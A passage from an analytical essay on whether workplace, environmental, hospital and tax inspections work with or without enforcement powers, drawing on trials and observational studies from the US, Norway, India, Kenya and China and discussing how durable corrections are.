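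Duflo and colleagues favour the explanation that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The trial required the regulator to assign them at random, whereas it normally chose its own targets. They find that it inspected half of all plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Suppose that one plant in ten is very dirty and the regulator already visits it ten times a year. If the regulator assigns ten more visits at random, on average one goes to the dirty plant, where an eleventh visit adds little, and nine go to plants with much less to clean up. Using a model of the regulator's behaviour, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would, even though it had poor information about plants' pollution.

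Choosing workplaces by lottery similarly reduced the benefit of OSHA's inspections. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest reductions. Inspecting those where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The average effect of a random inspection is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a well-targeted one, with or without enforcement powers.

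The Gujarat trial also bears on penalties. An extra inspection imposed about half as much cost on a plant as an ordinary one, Duflo and colleagues estimate, because it was less likely to hit an extreme polluter, and the regulator largely reserved costly measures for those. The treatment plants thus received many more visits and citations, with less expense attached to each visit. That is some way towards inspection without enforcement powers, and the weak response is what the deterrence formula would predict. But these plants were also cleaner on average than the regulator's usual targets, so they had less to correct, and the trial cannot say which reason mattered more. (A separate trial in Gujarat changed the pay of private auditors and left official visits alone.)

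Inspections had clearer results in Kenya, where they were used to introduce new minimum standards for patient safety. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022), in *Randomized Regulation*, studied all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. They grouped the facilities into 273 local markets and randomised whole markets, which let them see whether patients moved between neighbouring clinics. Depending on what they found, government inspectors recommended either closure or a timeline for improvements. Bedoya and colleagues report that compliance with patient safety measures rose in both public and private facilities, but more in private ones, and that patients moved from private to public facilities.

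Private facilities may have responded more because their owners would lose an income if the clinic closed, though they may also have started further from the standard. The graded response, with time to improve for most clinics and closure for the worst, resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. No group of Kenyan clinics received the same visits without the risk of closure, so the trial supports the package as a whole but does not show whether the timeline for improvement would have worked alone.

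### Inspection, advice or neither in Norwegian home care

Only one of these trials gave some workplaces an inspection and others only advice. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority and the National Institute of Occupational Health (STAMI) ran it in municipal home-care services. The work involves heavy lifting, time pressure and emotional strain, and Norwegian home-care nurses have a sickness absence rate of 11%, about twice the national average. The main health results are in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024).

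STAMI's researchers randomised municipalities because everyone in a home-care service shares the same managers and routines. Of the 96 municipalities that took part, the authority inspected the services in 30, invited those in 31 to workshops and did neither in the other 35. The visits and workshops took place between May and October 2019.

The inspected services had three weeks' notice. Inspectors visited their offices, but not clients' homes, and worked through a standard checklist on physical strain, the organisation of work and psychological pressures. They also gave advice. Afterwards each service received a report listing its breaches and what it had to do to avoid sanctions and fines.

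The workshops lasted half a day and brought together five to seven services. Managers, safety representatives and employee representatives presented problems in their own workplaces, and two labour inspectors gave them advice based on the law. Nobody examined the workplaces or issued orders.

Three weeks was not long enough for the services to fix everything before the inspection. Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues (2022) report in *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* that inspectors visited 29 of the 30 municipalities and found breaches in 28, with an average of seven each. All 28 had at least one breach serious enough for a formal order.

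Three months later, the researchers began asking managers about improvements to the working environment. In the inspected group, 97% said they had recently made some or would do so soon, compared with 81% in the control group and 78% in the workshop group. Managers and staff representatives had rated the workshops about as useful and educational as the inspections, so lack of interest does not explain why the workshops failed.

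Among managers who reported improvements, 77% of the inspected group, 68% of the workshop group and 48% of the control group said these included identifying hazards and assessing risks. Only the difference between the inspected and control groups was statistically significant. The workshop figure comes from just 28 managers, so the workshops may have had some effect that the survey was too small to confirm. Johannessen and colleagues also warn that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and a manager under a formal order has a particular reason to say that improvements are coming.

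An earlier analysis from the same project found no effect of inspections or workshops on a wide range of physical and psychological working conditions, as experienced by staff. There was also no significant effect on the staff's own reports of their health after 6 or 12 months. Garshol and colleagues measured sick leave using national records for 1,202 employees over the 18 months after each intervention. The table compares each group with the controls, after adjusting for earlier sick leave. A ratio of 0.89 means 11% less sick leave than in the control group, and the 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

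| Sick leave over 18 months | Inspection | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Days, muscle, joint and psychological disorders together | 0.89 (0.50–1.59) | 0.98 (0.54–1.76) |
| Days, muscle and joint disorders | 0.82 (0.42–1.60) | 0.94 (0.47–1.86) |
| Days, psychological disorders | 1.08 (0.35–3.31) | 1.16 (0.36–3.69) |
| Number of absences, both kinds together | 0.93 (0.72–1.21) | 1.05 (0.81–1.36) |

Inspection has the slightly better figure in every row, but the differences are too small to be meaningful and none is statistically significant. The intervals are also very wide. For example, the results are compatible with inspection having halved days of sick leave or having raised them by more than half. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that inspection is useless, that advice is useless, or that the two are equally good.

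The result on working conditions is more informative than the result on sick leave. Sick leave has many causes outside work, and 18 months of records may be too short to show the effect on disorders that develop slowly. But staff should have noticed sooner if managers had changed the lifting, rotas or workload much. The inspections apparently led managers to report more risk assessments without changing the work enough for staff to report a difference. This happened even though the inspectors could issue orders and did so in nearly every municipality.

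One reason Garshol and colleagues suggest is that a single visit or workshop may be too little, and repeated visits might do more. Another is that Norwegian law sets numerical limits for some physical and chemical exposures but none for psychological strain, which makes it harder for an inspector to say exactly what must change. If the second explanation is right, enforcement powers do not help much when the standard is vague, because a firm can satisfy an order by producing a document.

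The pandemic is another possible reason. It began less than a year after the visits, gave staff more to do and left managers less time for the working environment. Although it affected all three groups, it could still have hidden a modest effect.

Only 42% of the employees answered the first questionnaire, and 65% of those later dropped out of the surveys, though the sick-leave records had no such losses. The groups also differed at the start, because of chance and differences in consent. In the year before the trial, 27.6% of the control group had taken sick leave for these disorders, compared with 18.2% of the inspected group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it is large for a randomised trial.

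Even a much bigger trial would not fully show whether inspections need enforcement powers to work. The workshops differed from the inspections in two ways, since nobody examined the workplace and nobody issued an order. If the inspected firms had clearly done better, either difference could have been the reason. The workshop group also still faced some threat of enforcement, because the advice came from inspectors whose employer could later inspect and fine the firms.

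### The missing comparison

To isolate the effect of enforcement powers, a trial would have to send the same inspectors with the same checklist to two groups of firms and convince one group that nobody could punish it for what the inspectors found. None of these trials did that. OSHA's letter kept the threat but involved no visit, and the Norwegian workshops involved neither an examination nor an order. In California, Gujarat and Kenya, and in OSHA's lottery, every visit came from a body that could impose or recommend consequences.

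One practical reason for the gap is that a safety agency that finds a machine likely to kill somebody can hardly promise to leave it running for the sake of an experiment. If the agency kept the right to step in, managers would have reason to doubt any promise not to use its powers. An advisory body without enforcement powers could easily run the half of the trial that has no enforcement, but it would need a partner agency with those powers that was willing to inspect the other half to the same standard.

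The trials are no better at showing why an improvement lasts. The California firms had fewer injuries for at least five years, but throughout that time they could expect Cal/OSHA to come back.

The missing trial, in which an agency would suspend its powers over randomly chosen firms, also would not show what happens when an entire industry has no enforcement. The agency would still fine those firms' competitors, their lawyers would expect the powers to return, and they would still have safety routines from the years when they could be fined.

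## Workplace records: inspections with penalties, without penalties, and advice

Safety inspectors fine some of the firms they visit and not others, and researchers can use government records to follow injuries at both. These records cover more workplaces and more years than any trial, but the fined firms were not chosen at random, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

### American factories over twenty years

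The best-known comparison, Gray and Scholz's *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, began with 6,842 large American manufacturing plants and matched their injury figures from 1979 to 1985 with OSHA's inspections. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty, while inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect. The published version is *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (1993).

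The 22% applies only to plants that OSHA penalised, about 8% of the sample in an average year. Gray and Scholz estimate that OSHA's enforcement reduced injuries by about 2% across all the plants.

OSHA tends to visit dangerous plants, so Gray and Scholz studied the percentage change in each plant's injuries from year to year. A plant that is always dangerous then makes inspections look ineffective only if its injuries increase.

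*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2002) applied the same model to two later periods, adjusting for industry, year, and changes in employment and hours worked. The table shows the estimated change in injuries over four years, which is four times the average yearly effect.

| | 1979–85 | 1987–91 | 1992–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 6,842 | 14,386 | 8,161 |
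| After an inspection with a penalty | −19.2% | −12.0% | −1.2% (not significant) |
| After any inspection | −10.4% | −5.2% (not significant) | +1.2% (not significant) |

Inspections without a penalty had no statistically significant effect in any period. In the journal version, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) estimated the effect of penalty inspections at 19%, 11% and 1%.

They could not fully explain the decline. The last sample contained more large plants, where inspections have less effect, but the effect shrank in nearly every group they examined. A change in how employers handled injuries may explain part of the decline. By 1996, about half of the injuries counted involved workers who stayed on restricted duties instead of taking days off, and penalty inspections had never reduced such injuries. Arithmetically, this accounts for over a third of the decline. Rising compensation costs may also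 have pushed employers to improve safety whether or not an inspector came.

OSHA's managers also came to care less about how many violations inspectors cited and more about solving problems with firms, especially after mid-1995. Gray and Mendeloff expected this to make each visit more effective, but they found the weakest effects in this period. Much else changed in the 1990s, so this result isn't strong evidence against a cooperative style.

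The 1% estimate for 1992–98 may also be too low. OSHA may have picked plants whose injuries were already rising faster than elsewhere, and which would have done even worse without a visit. Gray and Scholz's 22% includes a statistical correction for this, without which it would be 15%. The same correction raises the estimate for 1987–91 from 8% to 15%, and a preliminary version raises the 1992–98 estimate from 1% to about 7%. But that 7% comes from only 860 plants, nearly all with more than 250 employees. The claim that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and other visits don't is therefore based mostly on factories in the 1980s.

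### Pennsylvania and Washington State

Evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that the effect had not disappeared. Between 1998 and 2005, injuries at single-site manufacturers fell an average of 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty. Inspections without penalties had no such effect, and neither did penalties at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1% for 1992–98. The Pennsylvania data came from compensation claims instead of a government survey, and left out the large multi-site companies. Plant size explains some of the gap. For plants with 100 to 249 employees, Gray and Mendeloff's estimates for 1992–98 imply a statistically insignificant fall of about 12% over four years. But they found no fall at plants with fewer than 100 employees, many of which would have been in the size range where penalties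 seemed to work in Pennsylvania.

Michael Foley, an economist at Washington State's labour department, and his colleagues studied ten years of the state's inspections and compensation claims. According to *The evidence is in* (2012), a trade press article, claims fell by about 25% at businesses with at least one citation and by 5% at businesses with no enforcement activity. These figures exclude construction, trucking, and muscle and joint disorders. The difference of about 20 percentage points measures the visit, the finding and the citation together, because the comparison businesses had no enforcement visit.

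Foley's team also studied consultation visits, which were not consistently associated with lower costs. Employers in Washington request these visits and are not cited for what the consultant finds. But they must still correct any violations (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Injury Claims after Inspection*, 2018), so even this service is not purely advisory.

Firms that ask for advice are also unusual. Michael Toffel, a researcher on the California inspection study, left consultations out of it for this reason. A firm that takes safety seriously may ask for a consultant when it has little left to fix, so the advice seems useless. Another may ask just after a bad run of accidents, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway, which makes the advice look effective. The Washington result is therefore weak evidence either that advice works or that it doesn't.

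### Did the other firms have anything to fix?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that many firms escape a penalty because they have done nothing wrong. Suppose an inspector visits 100 factories and finds that 40 have an unguarded machine, which causes a fifth of their injuries. The inspector fines all 40, but their managers would have fitted a guard without a fine, and do so as soon as the inspector points out the danger. Injuries fall by 20% at the fined factories and stay the same at the other 60. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that penalties work and that inspection alone does nothing, even though the inspections caused the whole reduction.

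OSHA's records closely resemble this example. In Gray and Mendeloff's data, inspections that imposed a penalty and inspections that cited a serious violation overlapped by 95–99%, so the two groups are almost the same. The data can show that plants improved after such inspections, but they can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of finding a serious violation.

The comparison was especially poor in the early 1980s. From 1981 to 1986, an OSHA inspector on a planned visit first checked the plant's injury records and, if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average, left without inspecting the workplace. These visits never led to a penalty, which helps to explain why only about a third of inspections in the first period did, compared with about two-thirds later. The finding that inspection without a penalty does nothing thus came partly from records checks at safer plants.

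Visits in response to a worker's complaint did not follow this procedure, which allows a rough check. In 1979–85, injuries fell by about 17% over four years after a penalty inspection, whether OSHA had planned it or a worker had complained. Among plants with a planned inspection in the previous four years, about 42% had received a penalty from one. The figure for complaint inspections was 38%. If visits without a penalty did nothing, the average effect of each kind of visit should be roughly the share with a penalty multiplied by 17%:

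Planned visits: 0.42 × 17% ≈ 7% expected, 6% estimated

Complaint visits: 0.38 × 17% ≈ 6% expected, 13% estimated

Planned visits without a penalty seem to have had no effect on injuries, as one would expect if inspectors often checked only the firm's records. But complaint visits reduced injuries by about twice as much as penalties alone would explain, which suggests that some of them worked without a penalty. This evidence is weak, because workers may complain when conditions are unusually bad, and injuries might then have fallen anyway. The same calculation for 1987–91 also shows no sign of a benefit from visits without a penalty.

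By then OSHA was abandoning the records checks, so they can't explain why unpenalised visits still had no detectable effect. The lack of serious violations could explain it, since most of the unpenalised plants may have had little to correct. But the result would be the same if inspectors were useless without fines.

Gray and Mendeloff also tested whether the penalised plants were simply recovering from a bad year. Their results barely changed when they allowed for injuries to fall after an unusually high year. Inspections that found serious violations probably did reduce injuries in the 1980s, but it is much less clear that the fines were necessary.

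### Small fines and managers' attention

Fines seem too small to explain the improvement on their own. Foley put the average OSHA penalty at about $500 or $600 and called the effect of enforcement "surprisingly strong given how weak OSHA penalties are". *Analyzing the Equity and Efficiency of OSHA Enforcement* (Gray and Scholz, 1991) found that small penalties reduced injuries as much as larger ones. If managers were only comparing the fine with the cost of repairs, they should have responded more to larger fines.

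Studies disagree on whether higher penalties make enforcement more effective. Schubert and colleagues cite research in which high penalties did and low ones did not. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of mines between 2004 and 2009, found that mines had significantly fewer accidents only when higher penalties were combined with more frequent inspections. One possible reason is that managers ignore large fines they never expect to receive.

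Gray and Scholz favor managers' attention as the explanation for their results. If a firm repaired only the hazard that the inspector cited, only injuries of that kind should fall. In *Inside the black box* (2005), Mendeloff and Gray found that citations reduced the related injuries, but that inspections also affected a wider range of injuries. In *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (2010), Haviland, Burns and colleagues found that in Pennsylvania, citations over protective equipment prevented the most injuries. They also concluded that some inspections led managers to take safety measures beyond what the standards required.

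If attention is what matters, an inspector without enforcement powers might achieve some of the same effect by showing managers a serious danger. But we can't tell from the OSHA records how managers would respond to a serious finding from an inspector who couldn't fine them, because OSHA almost always attached a fine. Even a $500 fine came from an agency that could return and impose a much higher penalty if the firm had not corrected the hazard, so the small fine may have mattered mainly as a sign that ignoring the inspector would become expensive.

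### Designs that reduce the selection problem

Following the same plant over time, as Gray and Scholz did, controls for differences between plants that never change, such as a dangerous production process, but not for whether there was a hazard for the inspector to find.

A better comparison comes from an OSHA programme that targeted workplaces with injury rates above a set level. Workplaces just above the cutoff were much more likely to be inspected than almost identical ones just below it, so comparing the two groups largely avoids the problem that dangerous firms attract inspectors. Inspections reduced injuries involving days off, restricted work or a job transfer in the following calendar year, but not in later years. Because OSHA could fine any firm it inspected, this comparison can't separate the effect of inspection from the effect of possible fines.

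To isolate the effect of penalties, a researcher needs two firms with the same violation, only one of which is fined, for a reason unrelated to the firm. If an agency assigns inspectors by rota, and some inspectors fine firms for faults that others only warn about, the researcher could compare firms that got a strict inspector with firms that got a lenient one. This comparison would still mislead if strict inspectors also found more hazards or explained them better. A sudden change in the size of fines would avoid that problem, but it would also affect firms that nobody had inspected, and so mix general deterrence with specific deterrence.

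Some studies come from countries where inspectors choose whether to issue an order. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections with orders did more to improve risk management and reduce injuries than inspections without them. The original objection applies to these studies too, because inspectors presumably issue orders where they find something wrong.

CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's evidence service, is similarly cautious. Its *OSHA Enforcement* gives the lowest rating for causal evidence to the study of three periods, the Pennsylvania study and the Washington study, and rates the California study higher. CLEAR counts five studies of OSHA inspections with moderate causal evidence and none with high.

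### Why two reviews disagree

Two teams reviewed much the same literature, up to 2013, and described it very differently. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (2016), Tompa and colleagues screened 11,947 citations and kept 43 studies. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries.

Accounts of the review differ on how strong the evidence is that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries. AWCBC, an association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, reports "strong evidence". The Institute for Work & Health, which ran the review, calls the evidence moderate, and researchers who later summarised the published paper called it moderate to limited. "Moderate" is therefore the better description, and the selection problem is a reason to treat even that rating with caution.

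Tompa's team reached an even weaker conclusion about advice. They found no evidence that consultation has an effect, but this does not show that it has none. Tompa says more research is needed on consultations more comprehensive than those in the studies he reviewed.

The other review, *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, by Mischke and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses health evidence, found 23 studies, including six on the opinions of workers or employers. Two randomised trials covering 1,414 workplaces found no difference between inspected and uninspected workplaces after a year. Other studies with short or medium follow-up found either no change or a fall of about 10%. After more than three years, one non-randomised study found 23% fewer injuries and another found a substantial fall in accidents. Mischke and colleagues concluded that inspections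 reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and rated the evidence as low to very low quality.

The contrast between short-term and long-term results comes mainly from comparing different studies with different methods, so it does not show that the same firms responded slowly and then improved.

In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke and colleagues report that citations or heavier penalties might reduce injuries or improve compliance in small firms, but only in the short term. They call the effect of fines uncertain. They found no usable studies of warnings, which of the tools they considered would be closest to inspection without enforcement powers.

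The two teams included different studies and also judged evidence by different standards. Tompa's method ranks evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies, so several decent observational studies that agree can amount to strong evidence. Cochrane rated observational studies lower because they might have missed other causes. Cochrane's approach is more appropriate for deciding whether penalties themselves cause the improvement, because if every study compares firms that had serious violations with firms that did not, they can all be wrong for the same reason even when they agree. Tompa's conclusion still supports the narrower claim that injuries repeatedly fell after inspectors found and penalised violations.

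Tompa's earlier review, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), similarly found strong evidence for penalties that firms had actually received, but limited to mixed evidence for inspections in general.

### Newer evidence

More recent reviews reach more confident conclusions about inspections in general but do little to separate their effect from that of penalties. In 2026, Schubert and colleagues estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). The two newest studies in that average gave a smaller reduction of 11%. The risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

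The 25% figure is a poor guide to what any particular inspectorate would achieve. Chance could not explain more than 99% of the variation between the injury studies' results. Schubert and colleagues also did not formally assess the studies for bias, so combining them could not remove the selection problem. According to Schubert and colleagues, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect, with enforcement of safety laws reducing the odds of an accident by about 5% over three years or more.

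Results also vary between industries. In recent Canadian research that Schubert and colleagues reviewed, compensation claims fell at transport companies only in the second year, after more than one inspection. Claims at construction companies rose in the first year, and claims in manufacturing showed no clear change.

The more encouraging findings about advice concern advice given alongside inspections. Schubert and colleagues describe American evidence that inspections and consultations together might prevent more deaths than inspections alone. Lower death rates were associated with more inspections and consultations, but not with higher average penalties. In two other studies, firms introduced more safety measures when a consultation session for managers followed the inspection. This suggests an inspectorate can gain from explaining problems as well as citing them. As in the Norwegian workshops,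 though, the firms receiving this advice still faced an agency with enforcement powers.

Publicity might give inspectors another way to influence firms. Tompa suggests publishing information about employers who break the rules, because he found that the chance of an inspection has less effect than an actual penalty. OSHA combined publicity with punishment in 1986, when it began imposing very large, highly publicised fines for keeping false or incomplete injury records. Gray and Mendeloff note that these fines may have made firms report injuries more fully, which would make safety appear to worsen in the official figures. An inspector without enforcement powers can publicise only findings, and customers or investors may take these less seriously if no authority has acted on them.

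## What happens after the inspector leaves

A fall in injuries averaged over four years could be a modest improvement that held or a large one that vanished after the first year. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow the same organisations before, during and after a visit. Some organisations prepare for the inspector and relax afterwards, so their performance peaks around the visit. Some make real corrections that decay over months or years. Others make corrections that a later inspector finds still in place. One organisation can show all three patterns on different items.

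### What decay costs

Suppose an inspection cuts injuries at a factory by 10% in the first year, the effect halves each year after that, and inspectors come every four years.

Average improvement = (10% + 5% + 2.5% + 1.25%) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.7%

A researcher who measured only the first year would report an effect more than twice the true average. If inspectors came every two years and each visit restored the full 10%, the average would rise to 7.5%, but the inspectorate would have to make twice as many visits. If inspectors kept to the four-year cycle and the effect faded by only a tenth each year, the average would be 8.6%. Making corrections last can therefore raise the average effect more than doubling the number of inspections would.

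### Hospitals during the visit

The Joint Commission, an American body that accredits hospitals, inspects them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. A hospital that loses accreditation may be publicly censured or even close, so the visits matter a great deal to managers.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether patient mortality differs while surveyors are in the hospital. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, they studied 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 and compared each survey with the three weeks before and after it. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that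 7.03% of patients admitted during a survey died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. That is about one fewer death for every 550 patients.

The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Adjusted for differences between patients, the fall was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74). Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions, which counts against the possibility that hospitals lowered mortality by turning away risky patients.

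These patients benefited before the surveyors had reported anything, so the hospitals can't have been fixing problems the surveyors had reported. Staff were presumably more careful because somebody was watching. Jena, a physician and researcher, called the visits "an enormous fire drill for hospitals" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests were no rarer than usual, and preventable complications after surgery fell only slightly.

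The 7.21% figure combines the weeks before and after a survey, so on its own it can't show how quickly the benefit disappeared. Healthcare Dive reports that the same vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths at large teaching hospitals. This assumes staff could keep it up for 52 weeks, which is doubtful if they manage one week by putting off other work.

*Under the Spotlight*, a 2026 paper on visits to companies in China, cites research showing that American polluters also emit significantly less on days when they know government air monitors are scheduled to take readings.

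### One hospital over four years

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) followed a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi through a full accreditation cycle. The Joint Commission's international arm surveyed the hospital in December 2009 and was due back three years later. Each month from January 2009 to December 2012, the researchers checked a random 24% of patient records against 27 measures, such as whether staff had assessed a patient's pain or completed a consent form.

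Scores rose steeply in the year before the survey as the hospital prepared for it, then dropped immediately afterwards. The hospital still kept most of the gain for three years, with average compliance levelling off at about 90%, some 20 percentage points above where it had started.

The preparation was less widespread than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 74% of the measures improved significantly before the survey, but in the detailed results 20 of the 27 measures were rising and only 13 of those rises were statistically significant.

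The statistical model also exaggerates the drop after the survey. Devkaran and O'Farrell fitted one straight line to each measure before the survey and another after it, then tested for a sudden change in level at the survey. For completed anaesthesia and sedation consent forms, the pre-survey line starts at 55.2% and rises 5.02 percentage points a month, and the model estimates a drop of 15.4 points.

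Fitted score at the survey: 55.2% + 12 × 5.02 ≈ 115%

Fitted score just after it: 115.4% − 15.4 ≈ 100%

Seven measures showed a significant change for the worse immediately after the survey. Six of them are percentages, and for all six the line fitted to earlier scores passes 100% by the time of the survey. For completed forms the line reaches 115%, which is impossible, so the apparent drop only brings it back to 100%, where it stays almost flat. The average scores did dip after the survey, but less than these tests imply.

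The plateau is also limited as evidence. The last months of data fall just before the next survey was due, so some of the 90% may reflect preparation for that visit. There was no comparison hospital, and other changes might have raised the scores. Most of the measures record whether staff followed a procedure. Mortality did not change significantly, which Devkaran and O'Farrell attribute to standards that deal more with processes and structures than with doctors' clinical decisions.

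Evidence from larger groups of hospitals is mixed. A Cochrane review led by Flodgren found two studies of external inspection in health care that met its criteria. One was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals, and the other tracked rates of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, around infection-control inspections in British hospitals. The reviewers could draw no firm conclusion, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (2015).

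*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) is more encouraging. Of 24 studies of patient outcomes, 15 found benefits, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. However, some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards with hospitals that did not, and well-run hospitals may both comply more and have fewer deaths. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) followed hospitals over time against a comparison group and found no significant improvement and a possible rise in deaths.

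### Chinese power stations

Between December 2015 and late 2017, China's central government sent teams of environmental inspectors to every mainland province for about a month each. In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) used these visits to study sulphur dioxide around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. The inspectors had substantial enforcement powers. Over the two years, they punished more than 29,000 companies and imposed fines totalling 1.4 billion yuan (about $224 million).

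Provincial governments learned of the inspection plan no more than six weeks ahead, but the teams visited individual firms unannounced. Karplus and Wu took readings from the air monitor nearest each plant and compared places under inspection with places not yet inspected. During the inspections, sulphur dioxide was 25 to 27 log points lower, or roughly 22% to 24%. The reduction then shrank, and between 24 and 36 weeks after the teams left, pollution was back at its earlier level.

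The 2023 journal version changes these estimates. It reports that concentrations were 25% to 52% lower during the visits and reverted by 54% to 62% once scrutiny ended. If the second range is the share of the improvement that was lost, the relapse was large but incomplete.

The plants could easily reverse the improvement by switching off the scrubbers that clean their exhaust gas. About 80% already owned a scrubber, and by one estimate, running it costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin. To check whether plants had instead cut pollution by producing less electricity, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with output at plants that do not filter them. These fell by only 3% to 7%, so most of the improvement must have come from switching on the scrubbers. In the following months, output rose above its usual level, which suggests that some plants had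 postponed production until the inspectors left.

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), however, in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, studied air quality across the cities of the inspected provinces and found that the first round's benefits persisted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarse particles. The two studies conflict on sulphur dioxide, though different methods may explain why. The evidence for a relapse near coal plants is stronger, because Karplus and Wu can also explain how it happened.

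### Companies after a tax audit

A firm can also behave worse after an inspection. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) combined American tax records with firms' financial statements to see how aggressively firms reduced their tax bills after an audit. Firms became gradually more aggressive for a few years, then sharply less so.

One explanation is that a recently audited firm may expect the auditors not to return soon, and so take more risks until another audit seems likely. DeBacker and colleagues find the pattern consistent with this reasoning, though tax records don't show what managers were thinking. An earlier presentation of their work (2013) mentions laboratory experiments in which people also tended to evade more tax right after an audit. OSHA's practice of taking a workplace off its target list for two or three years could have had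 the same effect, but injuries at those workplaces fell.

The same researchers found a better response in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018), which studied audits that the tax authority had assigned at random between 2006 and 2009. Taxpayers paid substantially more in the years after an audit. But the effect was short-lived where no third party, such as an employer or a bank, reported the income to the authority, and among taxpayers whose incomes varied a lot from year to year.

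Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic economic model of tax compliance gives little guidance on such paths because, like the deterrence formula, it assumes the odds are already known.

### Corrections that held

The best evidence of durable change comes from American factories. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) analysed 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 2006. Inspectors cited 28% to 48% fewer violations at a plant's second inspection than at its first. Declines at later inspections were much smaller.

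The gain wore off slowly. The longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the more violations the next inspector cited, but the increase was only about 15% over five years. For example, if a first inspection found ten violations and a prompt second one found six, a second inspection five years later would have found about seven. Ko and colleagues conclude that OSHA should probably give priority to plants it has never inspected and lengthen the two-year minimum between planned visits.

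This pattern is very different from the one in China, but the outcome measured is different too. An inspector has to see a violation and record it, while the Chinese monitors recorded pollution every hour, whether or not anyone was visiting. Some of the American plants may also have prepared for a return visit, even without knowing the date. And a plant's total number of violations can fall even when an old problem comes back, for example if the plant corrects three others.

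Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues therefore tracked individual corrections in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (2021). For serious violations of 91 common standards that OSHA cited between 1992 and 2002, they checked whether inspectors cited the same plant under the same standard again within ten years. OSHA itself labelled only about 1 violation in 250 a failure to correct and 1.5% a repeat, which makes relapse look very rare.

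These labels miss many repeat violations. Until 2008, for example, OSHA counted a violation as a repeat only if it recurred within three years. Many later visits also covered just one part of the plant, or were made by a safety specialist who was unlikely to notice a chemical hazard. When Mendeloff and colleagues counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the median standard was cited again in 7.6% of later visits. Some standards were cited again much more often, as the table shows.

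| Standard first cited | Later planned inspections that cited it again |
|---|---|
| General machine guarding | 35.9% |
| Limits on exposure to dust | 30.9% |
| Engineering controls for toxic substances | 29.9% |
| Guards on power presses | 22.9% |
| Regular checks of procedures for locking off power | 21.3% |
| Training for workers exposed to lead | 20.8% |
| Written programme on hazardous chemicals | 13.4% |

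The general guarding figure is too high as a measure of relapse, because the second citation may concern a different machine. The median is probably too low, because inspectors miss violations. In an older study, a panel of inspectors estimated how often a visit the day before an accident would have caught the violation involved. For most standards other than machine guarding, their estimates ranged from 20% to 50%. If those rates applied here, the true share of plants in violation again would be between 15% (7.6 ÷ 0.5) and 38% (7.6 ÷ 0.2). The real figure may be nearer the lower end, because inspectors read a plant's file before they visit and know what to look for.

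Most corrections still seem to have lasted. The rate of renewed violations rose a little in the first few years, mainly for health standards, and then stayed roughly level until the tenth year. If the effect of a citation halved every year, many more violations should have come back by then. But OSHA could fine these plants throughout, and more heavily for repeat violations, so how long corrections last may depend on its enforcement powers.

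### What might make a correction last

None of these studies assigned durable corrections to some organisations and fragile ones to others. The features below are untested inferences from comparing cases that also differ in many other ways.

The evidence that physical investments outlast changes in habit is surprisingly weak. Mendeloff and colleagues found that the more time OSHA allowed for a correction, the more often the same violation returned. They had expected corrections that took longer, and so probably cost more, to hold better. In planned safety inspections, standards on machine guards and equipment design were cited again much more often than standards on training, even though training has to be repeated.

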